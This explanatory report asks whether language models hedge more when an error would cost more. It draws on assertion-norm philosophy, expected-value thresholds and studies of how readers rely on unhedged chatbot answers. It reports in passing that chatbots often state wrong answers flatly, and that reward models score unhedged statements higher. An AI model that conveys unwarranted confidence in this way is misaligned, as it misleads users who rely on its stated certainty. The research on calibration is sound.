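# Whether language models assert less flatly when more is at stake, and how to tell stable from situational confidence

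## What are flat assertion and conversational stakes?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can state an answer outright, qualify it, or decline to give one. Flat assertion means stating a claim with no word or phrase that qualifies the speaker's confidence in it. Conversational stakes are how much harm would result, and to whom, if someone relied on the claim and it was wrong. This report examines whether a model's choice among these forms depends on the stakes when the evidence for the answer stays the same.

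Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long the liquid form of Augmentin, a brand of antibiotic (amoxicillin with clavulanate), keeps in the refrigerator once the pharmacist has mixed the powder with water. In one conversation the user is preparing for a quiz, and in another the user is about to give a child a dose. The right answer is the same in both. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's label for the drug, *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (July 2026 revision), the user should refrigerate the mixed suspension and discard what is left after 10 days.

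Suppose the model answers 14 days. The quiz player loses a point, but the child may get a dose from a bottle that is past its date. Kaiser Permanente's *amoxicillin 200 mg/5 mL oral suspension*, a patient leaflet for a closely related medicine, gives loss of potency as the reason for throwing old suspension away. The two conversations share the same topic and evidence and differ only in the consequences of the error.

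Fourteen days would be an easy mistake, because it is the correct figure for a different product. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Amoxil, which contains amoxicillin alone, allows 14 days and describes refrigeration as preferable but not required. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Augmentin 250 mg-62.5 mg/5 mL oral suspension*, some brands of the combined drug last only 7 days after mixing and others 10. So the user has to name the product in both conversations. A model that hedged over "the antibiotic in my fridge" would be responding to a question with several correct answers, and an observer could learn nothing about stakes from its caution.

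A flat reply to the Augmentin question is "It keeps for ten days." A hedged reply is "It probably keeps for ten days", where a hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the speaker's commitment to the claim, such as "probably" or "I think". An abstaining reply, such as "I can't tell you how long it keeps; please ask your pharmacist", gives no figure. "It keeps for ten days, but check the label" is still flat about the ten days, since the advice to check does not lower the speaker's commitment to the number. "I'm certain it keeps for ten days" is not flat in the sense used here, because it contains a strengthener, a phrase that raises the speaker's commitment. Researchers treat such claims separately in experiments on readers.

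Chatbots do not use the three forms equally. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked them to identify the source. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

### Confidence in the words and behind them

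Expressed confidence is how sure the model says it is or sounds, in words or as a number. Internal confidence is an estimate of how sure the model is apart from its wording, which researchers usually base on agreement among repeated answers. If a model answered the Augmentin question 20 times and said ten days in 18 of them, its internal confidence in that answer would be about 90%, even if all 20 replies were flat.

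Both language models and people can sound more or less certain than they are. Ulmer and colleagues review research finding that people hedge out of politeness as well as doubt, and hedge more when addressing someone of higher status. Hedging words also don't correspond to fixed probabilities. Across the studies in that review, people used and understood "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%.

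Calibration is agreement between confidence and how often the claims are correct. In the notation that Ulmer and colleagues use, a model gives an answer ŷ with confidence p̂, the true answer is y, and the model is calibrated if

P(y = ŷ | p̂) = p̂.

If a model is calibrated, 45 in 100 of the answers it gives with confidence 0.45 are right. A model may be well calibrated in its expressed confidence but badly calibrated in its internal confidence, or the reverse.

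Calibration alone doesn't determine whether a model hedges, which matters for how it responds to stakes. A model that is 90% sure of the ten days, and right to be 90% sure, could say either "It keeps" or "It probably keeps" without misjudging the odds. The choice depends on its assertion threshold, the lowest confidence at which a speaker states a claim flatly. The model would drop "probably" if its threshold were 80% and include it if its threshold were 95%.

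### Three ways of raising the stakes

The stakes frame is the part of a prompt that tells the model what depends on the answer. Studies that try to raise the stakes do at least three different things, often without distinguishing them.

One way to set the stakes is with a scoring penalty. The prompt says that a correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses some number of points, and declining leaves the score unchanged. Because the penalty is exact, an experimenter can calculate when the model should answer. If a wrong answer loses three points, for example, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%, and the experimenter can check the model's behaviour against that figure. But the penalty affects only a score, and nobody in the scenario relies on the answer. A model could respond correctly to the penalty by treating it as an arithmetic problem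 about when to answer.

With a described consequence, the prompt mentions a person who will act on the answer and might come to harm, as in the parent's version of the Augmentin question. This comes closest to ordinary conversation, where users mention their circumstances in passing and rarely specify payoffs. But it is vague, because the model has to infer from a remark about a child both how bad an error would be and what to do about it. There is also no agreed confidence threshold above which a flat answer becomes acceptable.

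The third practice is to compare serious topics with light ones, for example medical questions with film trivia. This changes not only the stakes but also the question itself, its difficulty, the amount of relevant training text and the usual way of writing about the subject. Ulmer and colleagues counted uncertainty expressions in several bodies of text and found that their frequency depends heavily on the domain. The wording of five commercial models also varied with domain and conversational context. A model that hedges more about medicine than about films may just be following the style of medical texts. The subject also affects how readers interpret a hedge. In an experiment by Bonnefon and Villejoubert that the same review describes, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally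 common.

Both versions of the Augmentin question are medical and neither mentions a score, so a difference between the replies would have to come from the consequence described. This is the kind of stakes that users bring to a conversation, and published experiments have varied it on its own less than any other kind.

### What people do with an unhedged answer

The evidence indicates that readers treat a sentence with no marker of certainty or doubt as a confident claim. Flatness would matter little if they instead treated it as a claim of unknown reliability that they still had to check.

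The earlier result comes from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*. In their study, 25 participants played a game with an imaginary AI agent called Marvin. Each participant saw 106 trivia questions about national capitals, chosen so that few people would know the answers. With each question, they saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later. Because they never saw Marvin's answer, they had little except the wording on which to base their choice.

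Participants relied on strengthened openings 89.4% of the time, plain openings such as "The answer is" 86.3%, and weakened openings 9.5%. Leaving out every sign of confidence thus had nearly the same effect as claiming to be certain.

The low average for weakened statements, 10%, comes mostly from phrases expressing outright ignorance, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", which only 4% of participants relied on. Milder hedges were relied on far more often, with 44% for "I think it's" and 68% for "It is likely it's". If a model told the parent "I think it's ten days" instead of "ten days", reliance would probably fall, but by much less than the drop from 86% to 10% in the averages.

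Zhou and colleagues also ran a longer game with feedback to see whether people learn how much to trust a given speaker. New groups of 25 played 50 rounds. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking it up. When Marvin always used strengtheners with correct answers and weakeners with wrong ones, players made the right choice 97% of the time. For a second group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners in the first 20 rounds, and its wording was accurate after that. These players relied on the confident wrong answers 73% of the time, and they made the right choice in only 86% of the later, accurate rounds. For a third group, Marvin instead gave five correct answers with needless hedges. These players scored 66% at first but later reached 98%. Misplaced confidence therefore lowered players' scores for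 longer than needless hedging did, although the groups were small and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to screen out spam.

Users of that generation of models also mostly got plain statements. In 2023 the same researchers put multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models, and without special instructions only 5% of the answers contained any marker of confidence. Training may partly explain this. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge. The openly available one that Zhou and colleagues examined gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86, so a model trained on such scores would learn to leave out expressions of uncertainty.

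All of those participants were in the United States and read English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) repeated the basic task with bilingual speakers, 45 for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person answered 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, so the researchers could compare the same reader in both. Participants again saw only the opening of the AI's reply. For each language, models generated 25 openings at three strengths of certainty, and the researchers wrote five plain ones.

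Reliance on strengthened openings averaged 65%. To measure the danger, Rathi and colleagues multiplied this rate by the share of a model's strengthened answers that were wrong, and called the product overreliance risk. The figures for GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, were as follows:

| Language | Readers' reliance on strengthened answers | Strengthened answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
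|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is a projection. It combines reliance rates from geography trivia with error rates from a multiple-choice test that spans 57 subjects, so no reader in the study accepted 11.7% wrong answers. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese, so more hedging does not guarantee more caution in the reader.

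The two studies mostly agree about plain statements. Rathi and colleagues describe people as relying on them even more than on strengthened ones, while the 2024 experiment found slightly less reliance on plain statements than on strengthened ones. In both cases, readers do not take a missing hedge as a reason to check. The overall level of reliance is less certain. English strengtheners drew 89% reliance in one study and 66% in the other, but the studies used different participants and phrases, so neither number should be treated as a general fact about users.

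Neither study varied the stakes. The questions were trivia, and a wrong answer lost a player at most one point in a game, with no effect on anyone's pay in the scored rounds. The findings therefore describe quiz players. A parent holding a bottle of Augmentin might well check the label however the chatbot phrases its answer, but might not if the answer is only "fourteen days", with nothing to prompt a second look.

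Do models give fewer flat replies when a child's dose depends on the answer, if the product, the question and the evidence stay the same? If so, is the change a fault or the result of a consistent rule? A model might require more confidence before asserting something flatly whenever an error would be more serious. Zhou and colleagues recommend something similar, with a lower bar for expressing certainty in entertainment than in critical tasks, though people dispute whether stakes should matter to a speaker at all. If the model followed that rule in every situation tested, it would have a stable disposition, and we could predict its hedge to the parent from its confidence and how serious an error would be. Another model might hedge to the parent because the message sounded anxious, and answer flatly to the next parent, who sounded calm. Its confidence would be situational because it would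 change with the conversation while the evidence stayed the same, and no such rule would explain the change. The two models could still give identical replies in a single pair of conversations.

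## Should a speaker hedge more when an error would cost more?

Whether the parent should get a more guarded reply than the quiz player, on the same evidence, depends on what entitles a speaker to state something flatly. Philosophers have debated this since the 1990s under the name "norms of assertion". Some who disagree about much else accept that speakers should be more careful when more is at stake, but they explain it differently. Their explanations matter for judging a chatbot because some philosophers attribute the change to what the speaker knows and others to the risk the speaker is willing to take.

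### What entitles a speaker to a flat assertion

In 1996 the philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that assertion has a single rule of its own, that one must assert a claim only if it has a certain property. Much of the argument since has been about which property. Williamson's candidate is knowledge, as Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on assertion, so a speaker should assert only what she knows. A justification norm requires only that she have good reasons for believing the claim, and a belief norm only that she believe it.

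Suppose a pharmacist reads a misprinted label and says that Augmentin keeps for 14 days. She believes it and has good reason to, so she satisfies the belief and justification norms. She breaks the knowledge norm, because nobody can know something false. A colleague who says "ten days" on a hunch satisfies only the belief norm. Another colleague, who reads a label that says ten days and repeats it despite distrusting it, satisfies only the justification norm.

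Lackey (2007) argues in *Norms of Assertion* that speakers can assert something they don't know and still be beyond criticism. In one of her examples, Stella, a creationist teacher who recognises that the evidence favours evolution, tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella does not believe this, so she cannot know it, yet she seems to be doing her job properly. Lackey concludes that the speaker only needs to be in a position where believing the claim would be reasonable.

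One of Williamson's arguments for the stricter norm is about lotteries. Suppose the organisers of a large lottery have held the draw but not announced the result, and a friend, going only by the odds, tells you flatly that your ticket did not win. Williamson thinks you could fairly resent this when you found out how little he had to go on, since he spoke with an authority he lacked. Adding tickets would bring the probability that he was right closer to 1, but it would not make his assertion proper. If Williamson is right, no level of confidence short of certainty justifies a flat assertion that rests on odds alone, which would be a problem for describing speakers by an assertion threshold.

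Jim Stone (2007), in *Contextualism and Warranted Assertion*, replies that the example is unfair because you resent your friend for seeming to report the draw. In Stone's version, both people know the odds, and the ticket-holder is about to spend money because he hopes to win. Telling him "Your ticket did not win" then misleads nobody, and Stone finds it perfectly proper. His diagnosis seems right, and it raises a problem for chatbots. A user who reads "It keeps for ten days" may assume that the chatbot has checked the label, when it may not have.

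The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article introduces stakes with an example in which you defrost a curry for a friend and remember, without being absolutely sure, that you made it for a vegan dinner. It may be fine to say "There is no cheese in this curry" to someone who mildly dislikes cheese, but it is bad to say it to someone with a deadly allergy to lactose. Mikkel Gerken and Rachel McKinnon both defend justification norms that accommodate such cases by letting the conversational context determine how much justification the speaker needs.

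*Which Kind of Norm?*, a supplement to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, distinguishes two ways in which the standard for assertion could vary with context. Some philosophers think that different norms apply in different contexts, while others think that one norm applies throughout but its demands vary. A speaker who followed a single norm of this kind would have a stable disposition, even if her wording varied.

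A defender of a fixed norm can also agree that the friend with the allergy should expect more care. Assertions are subject to morality and prudence as well as to any rule of their own, so a claim can satisfy the norm of assertion and still be the wrong thing to say. According to the abstract of Kvanvig's *Norms of Assertion*, everyone in the debate accepts that such norms can give way when a life is at stake. Whether the reason for caution comes from assertion itself or from ordinary decency hardly matters to someone choosing words for the friend, but it does matter to philosophers who want to infer something about knowledge from what people may assert.

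### The bank cases

Keith DeRose drew that inference with a pair of stories about a bank. In the low-stakes story, he and his wife could wait until Saturday to deposit their paychecks, and not much depends on it. He says he knows the bank is open on Saturdays, since he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the high-stakes story, a large check they have written will bounce unless their pay is in the account before Monday. His wife reminds him of this, points out that banks change their hours, and asks whether he knows the bank will be open. He says he doesn't and had better make sure.

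In DeRose's text, which *Against Contextualism* (2013) reproduces, he gives this answer while remaining "as confident as I was before". His evidence is also the same, so the two stories resemble the two Augmentin conversations. Schaffer and Knobe (2012) write in *Contrastive Knowledge Surveyed* that ordinary speakers are supposed to find it true that he knows in the low-stakes story and that he doesn't know in the high-stakes one.

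The stories differ in more than the stakes, because in the high-stakes version his wife also mentions a specific way he could be wrong. He might have stuck to his answer if she had said only that the check would bounce, and he might have backed down in the low-stakes version if she had said that banks change their hours. Similarly, someone who told a chatbot both "this is for my child" and "I've heard the storage time varies by brand" would find it hard to tell which remark caused any extra hedging.

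DeRose's explanation is contextualism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextualism in Epistemology* quotes his formulation, in which the epistemic standard a person must meet for "she knows" to be true varies with context. Talk of a bouncing check raises that standard, so the evidence from his visit two weeks earlier no longer meets it.

Jason Stanley argues that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for that person. On his view, a man with a large check outstanding needs more evidence to know when the bank opens than a man without one, even though "know" means the same in both cases.

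These accounts differ when the person with the information has nothing to lose. Suppose the parent phones a neighbour who once gave her own child Augmentin. If the parent says "She knows it's ten days", a contextualist judges the sentence by a standard that reflects the parent's situation, while Stanley judges it by the neighbour's situation. A chatbot is in a similar position to the neighbour, because the harm from a wrong answer falls on the user. On an account where only the speaker's own stakes matter, a chatbot would therefore have little reason for caution.

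Francis and Beaman (2023) summarise Kent Bach's view in *The role of confidence in knowledge ascriptions*. He thinks that when stakes are high, people demand more confidence and more evidence before they will say that someone knows something, but the requirements for knowing it stay the same. Gerken's explanation is that people who seem to be judging whether someone knows something are really judging whether that person has enough evidence to act.

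Stone makes a more basic objection, that the two bank stories involve different claims. In the low-stakes story, DeRose claims to know that the bank's policy is to open on Saturdays. In the high-stakes story, he admits that he doesn't know whether it will open tomorrow, since a holiday or a broken water main could close it. Both statements can be true under a single standard for knowledge. The same problem could distort a comparison of chatbot replies. "How long does Augmentin keep?" is a question about a product. A parent who mentions a bottle and a sick child may also want to know whether that bottle is safe. The model has no information about how the bottle was stored, so a hedge about it would be reasonable whatever the stakes.

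All of these accounts leave room for more caution in speech. DeRose and Stone agree that the standard for flat assertion varies with context. DeRose also holds that a speaker must know a claim to assert it, and concludes that the standard for knowledge varies too. Stone rejects the premise that assertion requires knowledge.

Stone's own example is a department secretary who gets a phone call from a visitor asking whether Professor Jones is in. She can see Jones's hat in the hall, which makes it, say, 70% likely that he is. If the visitor is a short walk away, she can reasonably say "Yes, he's in." If the visitor must walk barefoot through snow, or is carrying a serum without which Jones will die in twenty minutes, Stone thinks she should say "Probably he's in" and mention the hat. The hat is equally good evidence in all three cases, but a mistake would do more harm in the last two. Stone's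 rule is that a speaker may assert a claim flatly when her grounds make it likely enough to be prudent to act on.

In *Epistemic Invariantism and Speech Act Contextualism*, Turri (2010) keeps both the knowledge norm and a fixed standard for knowledge by letting the context change which speech act a sentence performs. On his scale, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, conjecturing requires less credibility than asserting, and guaranteeing requires more. So "It keeps for ten days" might be an assertion when said to the quiz player and closer to a guarantee when said to the parent. This gives the same practical advice as Stone's account, since a speaker who can't offer a guarantee should choose words that don't amount to one.

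### What ordinary people judge

These arguments rely on what speakers would find natural to say, so psychologists and philosophers have asked people. The answers depend heavily on how they ask the question.

In one design, the story fixes the evidence, and participants say whether they agree that the character knows. Francis and Beaman give the example of Elaine, a medical researcher who is correctly following a checklist to make a vaccine. In the low-stakes version, a mistake would give one volunteer mild cold-like symptoms. More depends on her work in the higher-stakes versions. Most studies of this kind have found little or no difference between low and high stakes, which counts against the view that the bank cases reveal an obvious fact about ordinary language.

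In the other design, participants say how much evidence the character must collect before she knows, and the stakes reliably affect their answers. For their own experiment, Francis and Beaman recruited 249 people online and kept 187 after excluding incomplete or suspect responses. Each participant read six scenarios in a low-stakes and a high-stakes version. In one scenario, a paramedic is driving to an accident and could check her route on a GPS. If she takes a wrong turn, a person with a broken arm waits longer in the low-stakes version, and 50 children die in a burning school bus in the high-stakes version. Every story ended with the character saying she was confident, so that participants would not infer that she had become less sure.

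Some participants gave the minimum number of checks the character must make before she "knows", and their average answer was 2.34 at low stakes and 4.19 at high stakes. Others gave the maximum number she could make and still "not know". The paper's text reports that this number also rose with the stakes, but the means in its results fell from 3.31 at low stakes to 2.43 at high stakes. Until someone resolves that discrepancy, readers can rely only on the results for "knows".

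The experiment also tested Bach's explanation. If high stakes work by making participants less confident, their confidence ratings should account for the extra checks, but they did not. However, the ratings measured how sure participants were that the character needed that many checks. A participant could doubt the paramedic's route and, for that reason, be very sure that she should check four times. The result therefore weakens one version of Bach's account but does little to weaken his main idea, that people demand more confidence before they credit someone with knowledge. Gerken's explanation also remains possible, since it makes sense to look at the GPS again before risking 50 lives, whatever one thinks the driver already knows.

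A separate group of experiments tests assertion more directly. Turri asked people whether Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex in her watch collection, should tell a guest that she has one. Participants overwhelmingly said no, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still said no when Turri varied the stakes. Taken at face value, this supports a norm that requires assertions to be true, whatever the stakes.

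Later work undermined that reading. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel pointed out that Maria knew her inventory was occasionally wrong. When they removed this detail and asked whether her statement was permissible, most people accepted it. Markus Kneer likewise found that people allow false claims if the speaker has good reasons for them. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann traced much of the disagreement to the word "should". People had taken it to mean what would serve Maria's aims, and telling a guest about a watch she doesn't own would not. When the wording made clear that the question was about obligation, the answers fitted a justification norm.

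Almost none of this evidence is about hedging. The stakes experiments measured whether participants agreed that "she knows" or how many checks they required, and Turri's participants chose between telling and not telling. People who demand four GPS checks instead of two would not necessarily put "probably" in front of their directions.

Another difficulty is that a hedge may lose some of its force when the outcome is severe, which is when the speaker most wants the listener to notice it. Bonnefon and Villejoubert's participants read "possible" deafness as likelier than "possible" insomnia, probably because they thought a doctor might say "possible" to break bad news gently. But the ten days in the Augmentin answer are not bad news, so the same may not be true of "probably ten days."

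### Which norm models expect speakers to follow

A study of Moore's paradox provides some evidence of which norms language models associate with assertion. The paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence could be true, since it may rain without my believing it, but I can't sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that by asserting that it is raining, I present myself as believing it, and then I deny that I do.

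Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 openly available models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. They wrote Moorean sentences about 200 ordinary facts, such as whether a side gate is closed, and attributed them to a character named Robin. The models generally judged these sentences less sensible than coherent ones but more sensible than outright contradictions. When Robin was reading the first half of a sentence aloud from a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points if the models reasoned before answering and 40 if they did not. So most of the models were responding to whether Robin was asserting something, as well as to the sentence's form.

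The researchers described 12 situations that combined facts, evidence and belief in different ways. For each, a model rated from 0 to 10 how likely Robin was to say each of four things: that the claim was true, that it was false, that she didn't know, and the Moorean sentence. They then compared the ratings with what Robin could say under different norms to see which norm the ratings matched.

Suppose Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. A justification norm allows her to say that it is safe, while a belief norm allows her to say that it is not. Answers from the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models fit the belief norm best, and nearly all the models answered that Robin might well call the skywalk unsafe. The K2 models were an exception, as their answers fit both norms equally well when they reasoned first.

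When the researchers reversed the task and asked which situations could have led Robin to say a Moorean sentence, the models often chose situations in which they had just ruled the sentence out. In the pharmacist example, this would mean denying that the one who distrusts the label would ever say "ten days, but I don't believe it", and then naming him as the likely speaker. Zheng and colleagues suspect the models were recalling a rule about a famous paradox. Qwen and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

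The models rated what Robin would say and made no claims of their own to a user, so the results don't show that chatbots assert whatever they believe. People often assert what they believe despite the evidence, so the ratings may be good predictions about people. The sentences were English templates, and larger commercial models might behave differently. Above all, nothing depended on whether the gate was closed, and none of the norms compared took account of the consequences of an error. A model that matched the belief norm here might or might not hedge when talking to a parent.

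### How much confidence a flat answer needs

Under Stone's rule, a claim must be likely enough to act on, and expected value is one way to work out how likely is enough. In an example from *Knowledge*, a chapter from Open Book Publishers, Ragnar is deciding whether to walk or take the bus. It probably won't rain, and if it doesn't, walking is better. He should still take the bus, because the risk of walking isn't worth it. The right choice depends on the size of the possible loss as well as on which outcome is most likely.

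Suppose a correct flat answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs L points, and silence scores 0. A speaker whose answer has probability p of being right expects

p − L(1 − p)

from giving it. Answering does at least as well as silence when this is zero or more, so p must be at least L(1 − p). Adding Lp to both sides gives p(1 + L) ≥ L, and therefore

p ≥ L / (1 + L).

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the speaker needs to be 50% sure. If it does four times as much (L = 4), she needs to be 80% sure, and at L = 9 she needs to be 90% sure. Stone's secretary, at 70%, may say "he's in" as long as a wasted trip is no more than about 2.3 times as bad for the visitor as a successful one is good. That is plausibly true if the trip is a short stroll on a nice day, and plausibly false if it is a barefoot walk through snow.

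Her probability is 70% throughout. Stakes can change the threshold without changing the probability, so a speaker who becomes more guarded may be just as sure as before and view the evidence the same way. The chapter on Ragnar distinguishes a standard for judging a choice from a procedure for making it, and an evaluator can use the formula as a standard without assuming that a speaker, human or machine, ever calculates L. Experimenters have tested language models against this threshold by stating the penalty in the prompt.

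The formula so far allows only a flat answer or none. To add a hedged answer, suppose that it is worth 0.6 points when it is right and costs 0.4L when it is wrong. These payoffs are only illustrative. They express the idea that a hedge makes a correct answer less useful and a wrong one less harmful. A speaker who is 85% sure then expects the following:

| Cost of a wrong flat answer | Flat | Hedged | Silent | Best choice |
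|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 | 0.51 − 0.06 = 0.45 | 0 | Flat |
| L = 4 | 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 | 0.51 − 0.24 = 0.27 | 0 | Hedged |
| L = 9 | 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.50 | 0.51 − 0.54 = −0.03 | 0 | Silent |

The same speaker with the same evidence should say "It keeps for ten days" in the first row, "It probably keeps for ten days" in the second, and "Please ask your pharmacist" in the third. The flat answer is best until L passes about 3.8, the hedged answer is best from there up to 8.5, and sending the listener to the pharmacist is best above that.

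The option to hedge also raises the assertion threshold. At L = 4, a flat answer beats silence above 80% confidence but beats a hedge only above about 86%. An evaluator who forgot that the speaker could say "probably" would call her overcautious for not answering flatly at 85%, even though hedging has the highest expected payoff there.

The case for hedging here depends on the difference between the figures 0.6 and 0.4. If a hedge instead halved both the gain and the loss, the hedged answer would be worth half as much as the flat one. The flat answer would then be best whenever it was worth more than silence, and silence would be best whenever it was worth less, so hedging would never be the right choice. A hedge helps only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. That could happen with the parent, who might check the label after hearing "probably", and so catch a wrong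 answer or lose a few seconds if the answer was right. It could not happen in the trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran, because the players couldn't see the answer and a hedge would have put them off right and wrong answers alike.

### Who should weigh the cost

A speaker could reasonably keep her wording the same whatever the stakes, reporting her confidence and letting the listener weigh the consequences of an error. If the chatbot says "I'm about 85% sure it's ten days", the quiz player can answer and the parent can read the label, without the chatbot having to guess how bad a mistake would be. The listener usually knows that better than the speaker does, and many people with different things to lose may read the same answer.

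A speaker who hedges more when the stakes are higher makes her words harder to interpret. When she says "probably", the listener can't tell whether her evidence is weak or she is worried about what he will do. If he assumes her evidence is weak, he may discount a claim that deserves his trust. If he adds his own caution to hers, he counts the same risk twice. A speaker who hedges the same way whatever the stakes avoids both problems.

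The objection works best when confidence is given as a number. Ordinary hedges are too vague to support it, and readers take an unhedged statement as a confident one. Even with a number, the listener has to know what harm an error could do. A parent who doesn't know that old suspension loses potency can't weigh that risk, however precisely the chatbot states its confidence. A reasonable compromise is to report the same confidence to everyone and add the consequence for those who need it: "I'm about 85% sure it's ten days, and the medicine weakens after that, so check the label." Only the warning then changes with the stakes, so an evaluator who counted only hedges would miss the effect and would have to read the whole reply to find it.

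The argument for more hedging at higher stakes also assumes that silence and hedging do no harm in themselves, but in an emergency both may. The 85% speaker at L = 9 did best to say nothing. Suppose silence now loses 3 points because the listener spends time looking elsewhere, and a hedge loses an extra point because he stops to check. Silence is then worth −3, the hedged answer −0.03 − 1 = −1.03, and the flat answer still −0.50. She should answer flatly, although the penalty for a mistake has not changed.

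Stone's serum example falls somewhere between these cases. If the visitor can phone a second building while he runs, "Probably he's in" is useful to him and takes no longer to say than "Yes". If Jones could be nowhere else, "probably" doesn't change what the visitor should do, and any time he spends wondering about it is wasted.

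## How is a model's confidence measured, in its words and behind them?

To check whether a model follows a threshold rule like the one above, an evaluator needs to measure separately how firmly the model worded its answer and how sure it was. Researchers have several methods for each, and these can give very different results, even for replies as short as the three about Augmentin.

### Counting hedges

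The simplest method is to count the words in a reply that appear on a list of hedges. This takes little effort, and anyone using the same list will get the same count. "It keeps for ten days" scores 0 and "It probably keeps for ten days" scores 1. But "I can't tell you how long it keeps; please ask your pharmacist" also scores 0 unless the list includes phrases of refusal, so the most cautious of the three replies can get the same score as the flat assertion.

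Lists of hedges also match words that express no doubt. In "You may store it for ten days", "may" gives permission, but a list that contains the word counts it as a hedge. *You might think about slightly revising the title* (2023), a study of hedging between teenagers who tutor each other, repeats an example from earlier research: "I think that" arguably softens "I think that you have to add x to both sides", but it hardly softens "I think that you are an idiot."

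Some entries on lists of hedging terms aren't hedges. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) merged two earlier lists into one of 536 terms. Three reviewers judged that 386 of them made a statement less certain, 46 (such as "definitely") made it more certain, and 104 (such as "atypical") did neither. Simply counting matches with the merged list would therefore classify "It definitely keeps for ten days" as hedged.

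A count of hedges also doesn't measure how strong each one is. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, describe a radiology sentence that a model rewrote several times. "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". "Could" and "may" each count as one hedge, so the count changes only at the last step. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, add that sentence structure affects how confident a statement sounds, which no list of words can capture.

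Using a language model to pick out hedges solves some of these problems. For *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), researchers gave Google's Gemini a sentence and a medical finding, and asked only for words that expressed uncertainty about that finding. The most common was "or", which would be useless on a general list of hedges. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used a similar method to study the confidence behind each hedge in different tasks. They checked 300 samples by hand and found that 97% of the extracted hedges were correct and that the model had missed none.

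### Rating how sure a sentence sounds

A researcher can ask a judge how sure the whole reply sounds instead of counting words. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) defined a claim's decisiveness as the probability a reader would give that the claim is true, judging only by the reply. They used Gemini Ultra as the judge and gave it a rubric with scored examples. An answer with "I think" scored 0.8 out of 1, and one with "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scored 0.6. To test the judge, they inserted hedges into 100 answers and found that its scores generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret the same phrases.

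In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate how confident a sentence sounded on a slider from 0 to 100, regardless of whether it was true. The instructions gave 100 as the score for "There's no doubt", 60 for "I believe", 30 for "It might have been" and 0 for a refusal to answer.

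The table shows roughly how each method would score the Augmentin replies. For "probably", it uses the scores for "I think" in the rubric and "I believe" in the workers' instructions.

| Reply | Hedges counted | Model judge (0 to 1) | Human rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It keeps for ten days." | 0 | near 1 | near 100 |
| "It probably keeps for ten days." | 1 | about 0.8 | about 60 |
| "I can't tell you how long it keeps; please ask your pharmacist." | 0 | 1 | 0 |
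| "You may store it for ten days." | 1 | near 1 | near 100 |

The abstaining reply gets opposite scores because the rubric tells the judge to give 1.0 to any answer that avoids the question. Yona and colleagues excluded such answers, so this didn't affect their results. But if an evaluator reused the rubric and kept them in, a model that declined more often when stakes were high would get a higher confidence score. Human raters don't always score refusals as instructed. In one example from Tao and colleagues, five raters gave "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance" scores from 25 to 45.

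Ratings also reflect more than hedges. A rater might score "It keeps for ten days, but check the label" as less confident because of the advice at the end, although the claim itself is unhedged.

The main difficulty with human ratings is that people disagree. Tao and colleagues accept that both 30 and 70 are reasonable scores for "I believe the answer is apple." They collected five ratings for each of 10,000 sentences and kept only 12,762 of the 50,000. For each level of confidence the sentences were written to express, they discarded ratings too far from the average given by workers who had followed the instructions. That removed careless answers, but probably also much honest disagreement.

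They then trained a small program to predict the ratings from the wording. On 1,622 test sentences, its typical error (root mean squared error) was about 7 points. GPT-5's was about 14 when they just asked it for a score and 17 when they used the rubric. The small program had an advantage because it was trained on ratings that passed the same filter as the test ratings. Its errors on unfiltered opinions would probably be larger.

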